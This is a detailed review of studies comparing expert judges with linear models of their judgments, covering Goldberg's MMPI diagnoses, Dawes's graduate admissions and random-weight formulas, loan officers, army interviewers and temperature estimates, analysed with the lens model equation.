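Results from the other sources were less consistent. The typical model was ahead in five of the seven, but in a set of 181 patients it reached only 0.13 against the typical psychologist's 0.20. According to Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, staff had the patient's MMPI results for many of the diagnoses, so the criterion was partly another clinician's reading of the same test. They did not have the results for 300 patients from three of the seven sources, including the set of 181, which makes that set more important than its size suggests. In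 the other two sets, with 77 and 42 patients, the model was ahead by 0.02 and 0.10. Weighting the three by their numbers of patients puts the typical psychologist about 0.02 ahead. This does not overturn the main finding, since results from single clinics varied a good deal, but the finding has the least support among patients diagnosed without the MMPI.

Goldberg ranked all the predictors by their correlation with the diagnoses across the 861 patients:

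| Predictor | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scales (R_e) | 0.46 |
| Simple actuarial formula | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Composite of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of the composite | 0.33 |
| Typical model | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

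The 0.46 at the top is slightly inflated, because the weights behind it were computed from the same diagnoses they were then used to predict. The simple formula just below it adds three scales (defensiveness, paranoia and schizophrenia) and subtracts two (hysteria and psychasthenia).

None of these predictors is good in absolute terms. The typical psychologist's ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in diagnoses (the squared correlation), and the typical model for about 10%. Accuracy differed far more between psychologists, whose correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, than between a psychologist and his model.

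The best model, at 0.43, nearly matched the formulas fitted to outcomes, so it would be very useful to know in advance whose model to use. Goldberg looked for a way to tell without outcome data but did not find one. How well a linear model fitted a psychologist's judgments was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the group helped only a little in choosing a model, since psychologists who agreed closely with the group produced models about as good as its average judgment, while those who diverged produced models that were either much better or much worse.

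### The composite judge

Averaging the 29 ratings of each profile gives what Goldberg called the composite judge. Its validity was 0.35, higher than the typical model's 0.31 and that of all but four or five of the psychologists. The composite judge also beat the typical model in six of the seven separate sets.

Goldberg then fitted a model to the composite, just as he had to each psychologist, and this time the model did slightly worse, at 0.33. The terms of the lens model equation account for the difference:

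| | Typical psychologist | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| R_s | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the judge | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The biggest change is in R_s. If one psychologist is tired and rates a profile too high, the other 28 are unlikely to make the same error on that profile. Averaging 29 ratings cuts the variance of independent noise to 1/29 of its original size, which leaves very little noise for a model fitted to the composite to remove.

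The model still omits whatever a weighted sum cannot express, and that part was more useful in the composite than in the individual psychologists' judgments. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13 because averaging cancelled the noise in that part while keeping the knowledge that many of the psychologists shared. At its higher R_s, the composite needed a C of only about 0.09 to match its model.

This is the best evidence in the article that the gain came from removing noise. If it did, modelling should help individual judges but not a judge whose noise has already averaged away, and that is what happened. The evidence is not proof, because averaging cancels more than noise. It also cancels differences such as the unusual weight one psychologist might give the hysteria scale. The rise in G from 0.68 to 0.72 suggests that some of these unusual weights did cancel.

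The composite also shows that averaging judges is another way to remove noise, and in these data it worked better than modeling them. Averaging removes most of the noise and keeps the shared part of the judgment, whatever its form.

Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them. Pooling, however, requires every psychologist to rate every new patient, whereas a model, once fitted, leaves the expert free for other work. He suggested modelling the composite, or the psychologist who agrees with it most, when experts' time is short. The composite's model scored 0.02 lower than the composite itself but 0.05 higher than the typical psychologist.

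Few clinics could assemble 29 psychologists, and an average of three or four judges would still contain a fair amount of noise. A model might improve on that average, as Goldberg thought, but the one study he could cite, in which Cooke pooled six MMPI experts, did not allow a clear comparison between the experts' pooled judgment and a model of it.

### What the linear model leaves out

An R_s of 0.77 means that the linear model accounted for 59% of the variation in a typical psychologist's ratings. The other 41% may not all be noise. A judge may follow a consistent rule that is not a weighted sum, such as ignoring a scale unless it is very high, or may use information that the researcher did not list as a cue.

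Having judges repeat their judgments can show how much of their departure from a weighted sum is noise. Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rate them again several days later. For one of them, known as Judge 15, the two sets of ratings correlated 0.876. If this judge departed from a weighted sum only through noise, the best weighted sum should correlate with a single set of ratings at about the square root of that figure, or 0.94. The actual correlation was 0.948, so noise was enough to explain the departures.

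Judge 18 was almost as consistent, with a correlation of 0.836 between the two occasions, but the best weighted sum correlated only 0.829 with the ratings. Dividing 0.829 by 0.914, the square root of 0.836, gives 0.907, the correlation one would expect if the judge had no noise. The square of 0.907 is about 0.82, so the weighted sum leaves about 18% of the judge's consistent variation unexplained. This judge was following some repeatable rule that a linear formula did not capture. The two sets of ratings don't show whether it was a good rule.

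Goldberg's analysis used only one rating of each profile by each psychologist, so Hoffman's check was not available. Goldberg's composite allows a rougher check. If everything the linear models missed had been independent noise, averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings would have removed nearly all of it, and the composite's R_s would have risen to about 0.98. It rose only to 0.89, so a good part of what the models missed must have been common to many of the psychologists rather than random error.

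The rating procedure may have produced some of this common part. The psychologists had to fit their ratings of each hospital's patients to the same bell-shaped distribution, so a patient's rating depended partly on the other patients in the set. This matters less within single hospitals, but even there the composite's R_s was between 0.89 and 0.96, below 0.98. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later article, turns the same idea into a formal method that estimates non-linearity from the systematic part of judgments that a whole community of judges shares.

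Ganzach reanalyzed the same profiles and identified some of the rules. One concerned the scatter, or spread, of scores on the scales associated with psychosis. Two patients can have the same average on these scales even if one has moderate scores on both schizophrenia and hypomania and the other has a very high score on hypomania and a low one on schizophrenia. A formula that weights the two scales equally gives both patients the same score. The psychologists tended to rate the uneven profile as more psychotic, with good reason, because under the diagnostic practice of the time a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. They similarly took one very high score on the neurotic scales as a sign of neurosis.

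Both rules had some validity. Ganzach added the two measures of scatter to the simple five-scale formula, fitted the weights on a different collection of patients, and tested the result on Meehl's 861. The correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.44 to 0.46. When Ganzach swapped the two collections, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. Psychologists who relied more on scatter tended to have a higher C, with a multiple correlation of 0.62. So a positive C in Goldberg's data reflected real skill that the linear models did not capture.

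The gains are small, but earlier searches had found none. In 1971 Goldberg had tested 65 non-linear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI, and only one was related to what the best linear formula missed, no more than would be expected by chance. Ganzach succeeded by starting from the ratings and identifying the rules the psychologists actually followed. These rules were at least as valid for the patients whose diagnosis the MMPI had not influenced, so their validity does not merely reflect agreement between two groups of clinicians. Their validity for these patients may partly explain why the linear models did poorly on the 181 patients in the largest uncontaminated set, where the average C was 0.19, the highest of any set.

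But Ganzach had found another consistent rule in the psychologists' ratings, about how the neurotic and psychotic scales combine, that the diagnoses did not follow. A linear model discards this kind of mistake along with the useful rules, while a more flexible model fitted to the same ratings could learn both.

The remaining possibility, that judges used unlisted information, hardly arises in Goldberg's experiment because the psychologists worked from the profile. It arises whenever a professional meets the patient or reads a file that the researcher has only partly coded. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a survey of lens model studies, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found that C averaged 0.13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. They took this difference as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers'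 models. Using such information lowers R_s, as erratic judging does.

### The errors that stayed in

The typical psychologist's weights reached only 0.31 even when applied with perfect consistency, while the best weights for the same 11 scales reached 0.46. This gap of 0.15 is about five times the gain from modelling, and it comes entirely from G, that is, from how the psychologists weighted the scales.

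Ganzach traced much of the problem to the psychologists' tendency to largely ignore signs of milder illness, which were nearly as informative as signs of severe illness about which of the two diagnoses a patient had. In the weights that best predicted the clinics' diagnoses, the psychotic scales as a group counted for about 1.3 times as much as the neurotic scales. In the psychologists' average ratings, the psychotic scales counted for 5.4 times as much.

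Some psychologists also weighted the neurotic scales in the wrong direction. With the other scales held constant, high neurotic scores make psychosis less likely. Twenty of the psychologists treated them that way, six treated them as evidence for psychosis, and the other three gave them almost no weight. These differences explained much of the variation in accuracy. Across the 29 psychologists, the weight on the neurotic scales correlated −0.92 with validity.

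Ganzach blames professional training, which at the time concentrated on severe pathology and taught clinicians to look for it. He allows that the wording of the task may have contributed, since the psychologists were asked to rate "how psychotic" each patient was and might have given more weight to the neurotic scales if asked how neurotic each one was. The clinics' own diagnoses suggest that wording does not fully explain the emphasis on the psychotic scales. Staff who had seen the MMPI results gave more weight to the psychotic scales than to the neurotic ones in their diagnoses, whereas the two groups of scales predicted the diagnosis about equally well when staff had not seen the results.

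This is the shared misconception that Cronbach and Gleser had warned about, and the models reproduced it. Averaging did little to correct it because most of the group made the same mistake, and G for the composite was still only 0.72.

Removing noise may not fully explain the models' small advantage. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear formulas with random weights could also outperform real judges. Nobody had fitted those formulas to a judge, so their success could not have come from removing the noise in a judge's strategy.

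## Graduate admissions at Oregon, and formulas with random weights

Dawes had at first accepted the noise explanation. In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971) he modelled the committee that chose doctoral students for his department, psychology at the University of Oregon, and found that the model predicted the students' later success slightly better than the committee did. He explained this much as Goldberg had, but added another source of noise, which was that a run of unusually strong or weak applications can affect how a committee member rates the next one. A year later Dawes quoted this explanation and wrote that he had been wrong.

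### The Oregon committee

The students had entered the department between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they knew well enough on a five-point scale, from dropping out in academic difficulty to "outstanding". The 111 students had an average of nearly six raters each, and these ratings served as the criterion. Dawes describes the design in his 1979 article.

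The formulas used three cues: the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised admissions test; the undergraduate grade average; and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. The committee had more information, but its average rating of a student correlated 0.19 with the later faculty rating, compared with 0.25 for the model of the committee. A regression fitted to the faculty ratings reached 0.38 on students whose data were not used to fit it. The grade average alone correlated 0.21, slightly better than the committee, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013).

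A dean who saw such figures told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable.

The committee's correlation of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year and Dawes couldn't use the rest. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The model's lead of 0.06 is far too small to mean much on its own.

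The model of the committee was more useful for initial screening. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer recounts that Dawes found the committee had never admitted anyone who scored below a certain point on its formula. Rejecting everyone below that point would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee considered and turned down, and none of those it accepted. Dawes estimated that American graduate schools could save $18 million a year this way, assuming a committee spends ten minutes on each case.

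Before relying on the cut-off, Dawes tested it on the next year's applicants. According to Dawes and colleagues, he told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he included some who had failed it and seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better scores. Dawes checked the cut-off against the committee's own reading of the full files, so he needed no data on how students turned out.

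### Scoring only the students who got in

The faculty could rate only students who had enrolled, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Leaving them out distorts the correlations. Studies of bail have the same problem, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date.

Suppose that test scores and grades correlate 0.50 among all applicants, that their sum correlates 0.50 with later success, and that the department admits the fifth of applicants with the highest sums. If all the variables follow bell curves, the sum correlates only 0.26 with success among the admitted students, and the correlation between test scores and success falls from 0.43 to 0.16. Part of the drop comes from the narrower range, since the applicants most likely to fail are missing. The rest arises because students admitted with mediocre test scores usually had excellent grades to compensate,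 so test scores and grades correlate −0.21 among admitted students.

*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) uses computer simulations to answer critics who point to successful scientists with low GRE scores. If academic success depends on several variables, there should be a fair number of such scientists, so their existence does not show that the test is useless.

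Selection also lowers the measured validity of the judgment used to select more than that of other predictors. For example, a committee and a formula might each have a validity of 0.50 across all applicants and correlate 0.80 with each other. If the committee admits its top fifth, its validity among those students drops to 0.26 and the formula's to 0.30, because the formula's scores still vary more. Selection alone produces this gap, which is over half the size of the gap between the Oregon committee and its model. The Oregon committee may have been more or less selective, but either way the comparison is biased against it.

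A study at the University of Illinois avoids this bias because its judges had played no part in admitting anyone. Wiggins and Kohen (1971) gave 80 graduate students ten pieces of information about each of 90 first-year psychology students and asked them to predict the first-years' grades. The judges' average validity was 0.33, the average for their models was 0.50, and all 80 models predicted better than their judges. When 41 Oregon students predicted the same grades, 40 of the 41 models predicted better than their judges. These results support modelling judges independently of the 23 students at Oregon.

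### Ten thousand sets of random weights

Dawes had compared the model of a judge only with the judge, not with other formulas, so he could not tell whether the judge's weights were worth copying. He asked a research assistant to invent some weights. The assistant put every cue on a common scale and set its direction so that higher values should go with better outcomes. He then drew a weight for each cue at random from a bell curve and dropped any minus sign. He did this 10,000 times for each data set.

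Dawes and Corrigan published the results in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). They also tried unit weights, which give every standardised cue equal weight, so the researcher chooses only the signs. The table shows average validities. Fitted weights are scored both on new cases and on the cases used to fit them.

| Data set | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Unit weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
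|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's psychologists, diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students, first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon students, the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon committee, faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Yntema and Torgerson's learners | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

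The average random formula beat the average judge in four of the data sets and tied in the fifth. It beat the models of judges in three data sets and did worse in two. In 1972 Dawes wrote that random formulas had outperformed the models on average, which is true across all five data sets but not in each one. By 1979 he was saying that random formulas did about as well as the models.

A model most clearly outperformed random weights in Yntema and Torgerson's experiment, where people got feedback after every trial and so could learn how much each feature counted. Admissions committees and psychologists rarely get such good feedback. It seems reasonable to expect a judge's weights to be more useful when the judge has had some way of learning them.

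Unit weights beat the models of the judges in every row. In three rows they also beat the fitted weights on new cases, because there were too few cases per cue. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than unit weights, and the Illinois data had nine students per cue. Goldberg had 861 patients and 11 scales, nearly 80 patients per cue, and there the fitted weights were well ahead, at 0.46 against 0.34.

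That unit weights beat the average random formula is a matter of arithmetic. Adding up the cues gives the same ranking as averaging all the random formulas, and an average of positively valid predictors is more valid than the typical predictor in it. If k cues each have validity v and correlate r with one another, their sum has validity

v · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Adding together three cues that each have a validity of 0.30 and correlate 0.30 with one another gives a predictor with a validity of 0.41. Goldberg's composite judge gained from averaging in the same way.

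### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose five applicants have test scores and grades measured in standard deviations from the applicant average. One judge gives test scores twice as much weight as grades, and another does the reverse.

| Applicant | Test | Grades | 2 × test + grades | Test + 2 × grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
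| D | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| E | −1.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.5 |

The judges have opposite priorities, yet they disagree only about the order of B and C. Both formulas equal one and a half times the sum of the two cues, plus or minus half the difference between them. When the cues are positively correlated, people differ a lot in the sum and little in the difference, so the part the judges share dominates. With a correlation of r between the cues, the two formulas correlate

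(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The two formulas correlate 0.80 when the cues are unrelated, 0.93 when r is 0.50, and only 0.71 when r is −0.21, as it was among the admitted students in the earlier example. Weights therefore matter more within a selected group than in the full pool of applicants.

Getting a sign wrong harms a formula far more than getting a weight wrong. A formula that adds grades to the test score has zero correlation with one that subtracts them, whatever the correlation between the two cues.

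Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to estimate, in general, how much is lost by using equal weights. He assumed uncorrelated cues whose true weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave every cue a weight of 0.5. He calculated an expected loss of k/96 of the variance for k cues, but he forgot to divide by the width of the range, and the correct figure is k/48. With three cues, equal weights would explain 75% of the variance instead of 81%, which is still a small loss. But outcomes that predictable are rare in psychology, and the assumed range of weights excludes cues that barely matter. Wainer advised dropping such cues before adding up the rest.

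Goldberg's patient data show how much dropping weak variables can help. Unit weights on all 11 scales reached 0.34, while the simple actuarial formula reached 0.44. That formula also weights its scales equally but uses only five of them, so nearly all of its advantage came from knowing which scales to use.

### Weights that change with every candidate

If any sensible weights work as long as they stay fixed, then changing them from case to case should make predictions less accurate. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates assessed the candidates with interviews, tests and group exercises. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these overall ratings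 with formulas that combined the same seven ratings, to see how well each predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

They ran two simulations, 10,000 times each, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. One applied a single set of seven weights to every candidate, and the other drew a new set for each candidate.

| Sample | Experts | Redrawn weights | Fixed random weights | Unit weights | Fitted weights |
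|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

(The last column flatters the fitted weights, since Yu and Kuncel scored them on the candidates they had used for fitting.)

Fixed random weights beat the experts in 77% of the simulations for the financial company and in every simulation for both samples from the food retailer. Redrawing the weights from the same range for each candidate roughly halved their validity. The experts at the food retailer did about as well as the redrawn weights.

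These results do not show that those psychologists were weighting the seven qualities at random. Yu and Kuncel let the total of the weights vary, so two identical candidates could get different scores just because one drew larger weights overall. A person is unlikely to make that error, so the psychologists must have been making others to end up with the same validity. Two of the reported figures also seem inconsistent, though the averages may be sound. In the smaller food-retail sample, the experts and the redrawn weights have the same average validity, yet the article reports that the redrawn weights beat the experts only 8% of the time, when one would expect about half.

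A more serious problem is that each psychologist had assessed only about 9 to 14 candidates, too few to estimate individual accuracy, so Yu and Kuncel had to pool the psychologists' ratings. Suppose one psychologist always put leadership first and a colleague always put motivation first. Each would be consistent, but their pooled ratings would look like those of one person whose priorities kept changing. The study therefore shows how much accuracy is lost to inconsistency across a whole assessment programme, and some of that loss may come from stable disagreements between colleagues. A single formula for the whole firm would remove those disagreements, but a separate model of each psychologist would preserve them.

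### What the judge contributes

This evidence suggests that a judge's model beats the judge mainly because it is consistent and uses sensible cues. The judge's particular weights seem to add little. A formula's G, the match of weights in the lens model equation, is its validity divided by the best attainable validity. For the grades at Illinois, G was 0.72 for the models of the Illinois judges, 0.74 for random weights and 0.87 for unit weights. Noise still explains why the judges did worse than their own models. Dawes nearly gave up the idea that the model distils something valuable from the expert, but wrote in 1972 that he was "not quite yet willing" to abandon it altogether.

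Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded by analysis that replacing judges with their models should improve predictions slightly under almost any realistic conditions. But he gave no general conditions under which those models would beat equal weights.

In the expert's defence, a formula with random weights still depends on human judgment, because somebody has to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes makes this point himself, and with Corrigan he concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". His favourite example is a formula for marital happiness that uses two well-chosen cues, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In one study of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples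 did.

This defence works better for experts in general than for the judges in these studies. The Illinois students did not choose the ten cues, and Goldberg's psychologists did not devise the scales. Dawes and Corrigan also gave each weight in their random formulas the correct sign. This gave the formulas an advantage over six of Goldberg's 29 psychologists, who had treated indications of neurosis as evidence of psychosis.

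All of these comparisons score a formula against an outcome. The judge's weights might matter more when the goal is to reproduce the judge's own view, and Rorer's simulation suggests how much more. He programmed a computer to rate applicants on three cues by 11 different rules, some far from linear, and added enough random error that two sets of ratings of the same cases would correlate 0.60. He then fitted a linear model to one set and used it to predict the other. For 9 of the 11 rules, the model predicted the second set better than the first set did. In Rorer's account, the model had recovered what the simulated judge was trying to do.

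One of the rules gave the three cues weights of 1, 2 and 3. The best possible model of a judge following this rule would correlate 0.77 with a new set of the judge's ratings. Unit weights, which ignore the judge's priorities, would correlate 0.72, and the judge's own earlier ratings only 0.60. So even when the aim is to match the judge, most of the gain comes from consistency, and learning the judge's weights adds a little more. Armstrong describes a real case that supports this. Simester and Brodie (1993) modelled how 38 New Zealand judges sentenced sex offenders, and their model was about as accurate as one with equal weights. But they had only 67 offenders for 23 features, too few to estimate the weights well.

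Two judges' formulas can correlate highly and still differ on the cases that people care about. In the example with test scores and grades, the formulas correlate 0.93 among all applicants but rank the applicants differently in roughly one pair out of eight. In these pairs, one applicant has the better test score and the other has the better grades, so the ranking depends on how much weight the judge gives to each. A model with unit weights would weight scores and grades equally, which neither judge does.

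Sometimes people adopt equal weights because they cannot agree on priorities. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman, whose study Dawes recounts, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. Other weights could have changed the choice only among eight bullets, because every other bullet had a rival that was better on stopping power or harm and at least as good on the other.

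## Loan officers, army interviewers and temperature forecasters: when the model wins

A model of a judge sometimes predicts less accurately than the judge. In 1976 Robert Libby reported that most of a group of bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than models of them did. This was the only exception Dawes cited when he reviewed the field three years later, but others have appeared since. Whether the judge or the model predicts better seems to depend on how much noise the judge's answers contain and how much the judge knows that the formula leaves out.

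### Skewed ratios

Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 large industrial companies and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers classified 74% of the companies correctly on average, and their models 72%. The difference was about one company in 60, but it was fairly consistent, since just 10 of the 43 models beat their officers.

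These officers were consistent, so their models had little noise to remove. Libby showed them ten of the companies a second time, in some cases a week later, and Armstrong reports that they gave the same answer 89% of the time. If slips were equally likely on every company, each answer had about a 6% chance of being a slip. Removing every slip would then have raised the officers' accuracy from 74% to about 77%, or two more companies in 60. A model that missed even a little of what the officers knew could cancel that gain.

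Goldberg reanalysed Libby's data the same year and found why the models failed to capture some of the loan officers' knowledge. The ratios were severely skewed, with a few companies' values far from all the rest, and a weighted sum handles such cues badly.

Suppose a loan officer adds one point for every doubling of a ratio. Six companies with ratios of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 then score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best straight line through those scores correlates only 0.91 with them, even though the officer applied the rule without error. The line puts the companies at 8 and 16 more than two points apart, but those at 0.5 and 1 just 0.14 points apart. If the companies in danger have low ratios, the line hardly distinguishes between the cases that matter most. Using the logarithm of the ratio as the cue makes the fit perfect.

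Goldberg rescaled Libby's ratios to remove the skew and fitted the models again. After that, 31 of the 43 models (72%) beat their officers, up from 23%. In the lens model equation, the officers' understanding of the ratios had counted towards C, the valid knowledge outside the linear models. Once the ratios were rescaled, a weighted sum could capture it. How much a model of a judge leaves out therefore depends partly on how the researcher codes the cues.

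The percentages overstate the reversal. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average gain in validity in Goldberg's reanalysis at 0.03, the same as for his psychologists. Goldberg also fitted and tested the models on the same 60 companies. In his 1970 study, the share of winning models fell when he fitted them to few patients and tested them on the rest, so some of the 31 winning models here might not win on new companies. He also rescaled the ratios only after the simpler models had failed, although an analyst would have had good reason to do so from the start.

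Other studies of lenders also found little difference in accuracy between experts and their models. Armstrong describes a 1980 experiment in which 28 bank officers predicted loan defaults exactly as accurately as their models did. Kim and McLeod (1999), in *Expert, linear models, and nonlinear models of expert decision making*, modelled experts who predicted bankruptcies. One linear and two non-linear models did as well as the experts' average, but the most accurate expert outperformed every model. The non-linear models better captured the valid part of the experts' strategy that a weighted sum misses.

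### Interviewers who had met the conscripts

In the largest test, the interviewers did slightly better than the models built from their ratings. *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) used 116 Israeli army interviewers' assessments of 26,197 male conscripts. The interviewers rated each conscript on six dimensions and then gave an overall rating, from 1 to 5, of his probability of success. The criterion was disciplinary trouble, such as desertion or imprisonment, over the next three years. According to Armstrong, the overall ratings had a validity of 0.230, and models of the interviewers built from the six dimensions had a validity of 0.216. A gap of 0.014 could easily be chance in a study of 60 companies, but it probably isn't with this many conscripts.

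Armstrong blames a misleading cue, which the models used every time. The interviewers gave higher overall ratings to conscripts they considered independent, though there is no reason to expect independence to keep a soldier out of trouble.

Mistaken weights cannot be the whole explanation, because they lower G, the match of weights, which reduces the validity of the interviewer and the model alike. If the model has positive validity, applying its weights more consistently can only help. By the lens model equation, such a model can do worse than the interviewer only if C is positive, so the interviewers' departures from their own weighted sums must have carried valid information. If R_s were 0.90, for example, the weighted part would account for 0.194 of the interviewers' validity, and the other 0.036 would have to come from something the models missed.

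The likely source is the interview itself. An interviewer who noticed something that fitted none of the six dimensions could still let it influence the overall rating. In the same study, Ganzach and colleagues found that a mechanical combination of the dimension ratings (a different formula from the models of the interviewers) predicted better than the overall ratings, but that using both together predicted best. This supports the explanation, because adding the overall rating to a good formula should not have helped if it were just a noisy summary of the six dimensions. The result also fits Meehl's view that a formula can make use of an interviewer's impressions.

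The choice of criterion may also have made both look worse. The interviewers were asked about success in general, and independence might well help a soldier do his job even if it has no bearing on whether he deserts.

### Twelve guesses about the weather

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested models of people who knew rather little. They asked 1,440 Americans, recruited online, to estimate the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half the participants could first choose one of 18 large American cities and look at its temperature curve. Participants received no feedback on whether their estimates were right.

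For each participant and city, Hardy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the 12 estimates, with the month as the only cue, and read the predictions off the curve. They used a fourth-degree polynomial with a penalty that pulls the curve towards a flat line. To choose the strength of the penalty, they left out each month in turn and checked how well the other 11 predicted it, then picked the strongest penalty that did about as well as the best one. This produced 4,320 small models of judges.

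Participants who worked unaided were wrong by 16.1°F on average, and modelling reduced this by 0.75°F. Those who had seen an American city's curve were wrong by 12.7°F, and modelling reduced this by 0.63°F. Both reductions were about 5%. Modelling helped most with the southern cities and less with the other foreign cities, and had no clear effect for American ones. Seeing an American city's curve helped far more than modelling did, cutting the average error by 3.4°F.

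The obvious explanation is random error in people's estimates. Temperatures change smoothly over the year, so a May estimate well above those for April and June is probably a mistake, and fitting a curve lowers it. People may also guess more erratically about places they don't know.

Hardy and colleagues found that a much simpler method, replacing each month's estimate with the average of the two neighbouring months, did about as well as the fitted curves. But removing noise may not be the only reason it helped. Averaging also shrinks the seasonal swing, by about 13% for estimates that rise and fall evenly over the year. Suppose someone believes that Sydney is hottest in July and gives estimates that follow a smooth curve, swinging 20°F either side of the yearly average, when the true curve swings 8°F the other way. The average error is 17.4°F. Averaging neighbouring months reduces it to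 15.7°F, even though the estimates contained no noise, because a flatter curve is less wrong when the seasons are reversed. For someone whose 20°F swing was exactly right, the same flattening would add 1.7°F of error.

The penalty on the fitted curves also flattens them. That could explain why modelling helped most in the southern hemisphere and did little for American cities, where most people presumably had the seasons the right way round. The reported averages do not separate the effect of flattening from that of smoothing, but a method that smoothed the estimates without shrinking the seasonal swing would. If flattening accounts for much of the gain, the models improved on these participants partly because the fitted estimates were less extreme, and not just because they were more consistent.

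### How much hidden knowledge it takes to beat the model

Rearranging the lens model equation gives an exact dividing line between these outcomes. When G is positive, the model has higher validity than the judge if

C < [G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] · √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

The second factor shrinks as the judge becomes more consistent, from 0.42 when R_s is 0.70 to 0.16 when R_s is 0.95. An erratic judge therefore needs much more unmodelled knowledge than a consistent one to match the model's accuracy.

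Camerer combined analysis with evidence on how such quantities tend to be related in practice, and concluded that modelling should help slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He added that people can therefore apply the method "blindly" when information about the criterion is missing or vague.

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for three levels of expertise show how close real judges come to matching the model. The formula above gives the C needed to match it, and the gain is the model's validity minus the judge's.

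| Judges | G | R_e | R_s | Average C | C needed to match the model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Novices are far from the line, but experts are close to it on average, so many individual experts must be on the other side, and "blindly" is too strong for them. Without outcomes, a researcher can measure R_s but not G or C, and so cannot tell which side of the line a particular expert is on. Camerer's advice assumes that tasks without recorded outcomes resemble the tasks that researchers have been able to score. That assumption is reasonable, and the gain or loss from using the model is usually small, but the Israeli army would have been wrong to rely on it.

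### Armstrong's tally and the production managers

Armstrong found eleven published comparisons of experts with models of their judgments. The models were more accurate in eight, tied in two, and less accurate in one, which involved Israeli conscripts. He estimated that six of the eight gains were large.

His label can mislead because several of the studies report how often the model won, not by how much. He classes the loan officer result as a large gain because 72% of the models won, although their average validity rose by only 0.03. In five of the eleven studies, the researchers also tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them.

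One study in the tally measured the error directly. Thirteen experienced managers forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year, based on figures for the first one, two or three quarters. The models' average error was 6.4% smaller than the managers', close to the 5% in the temperature experiment, and their largest errors were about a fifth smaller.

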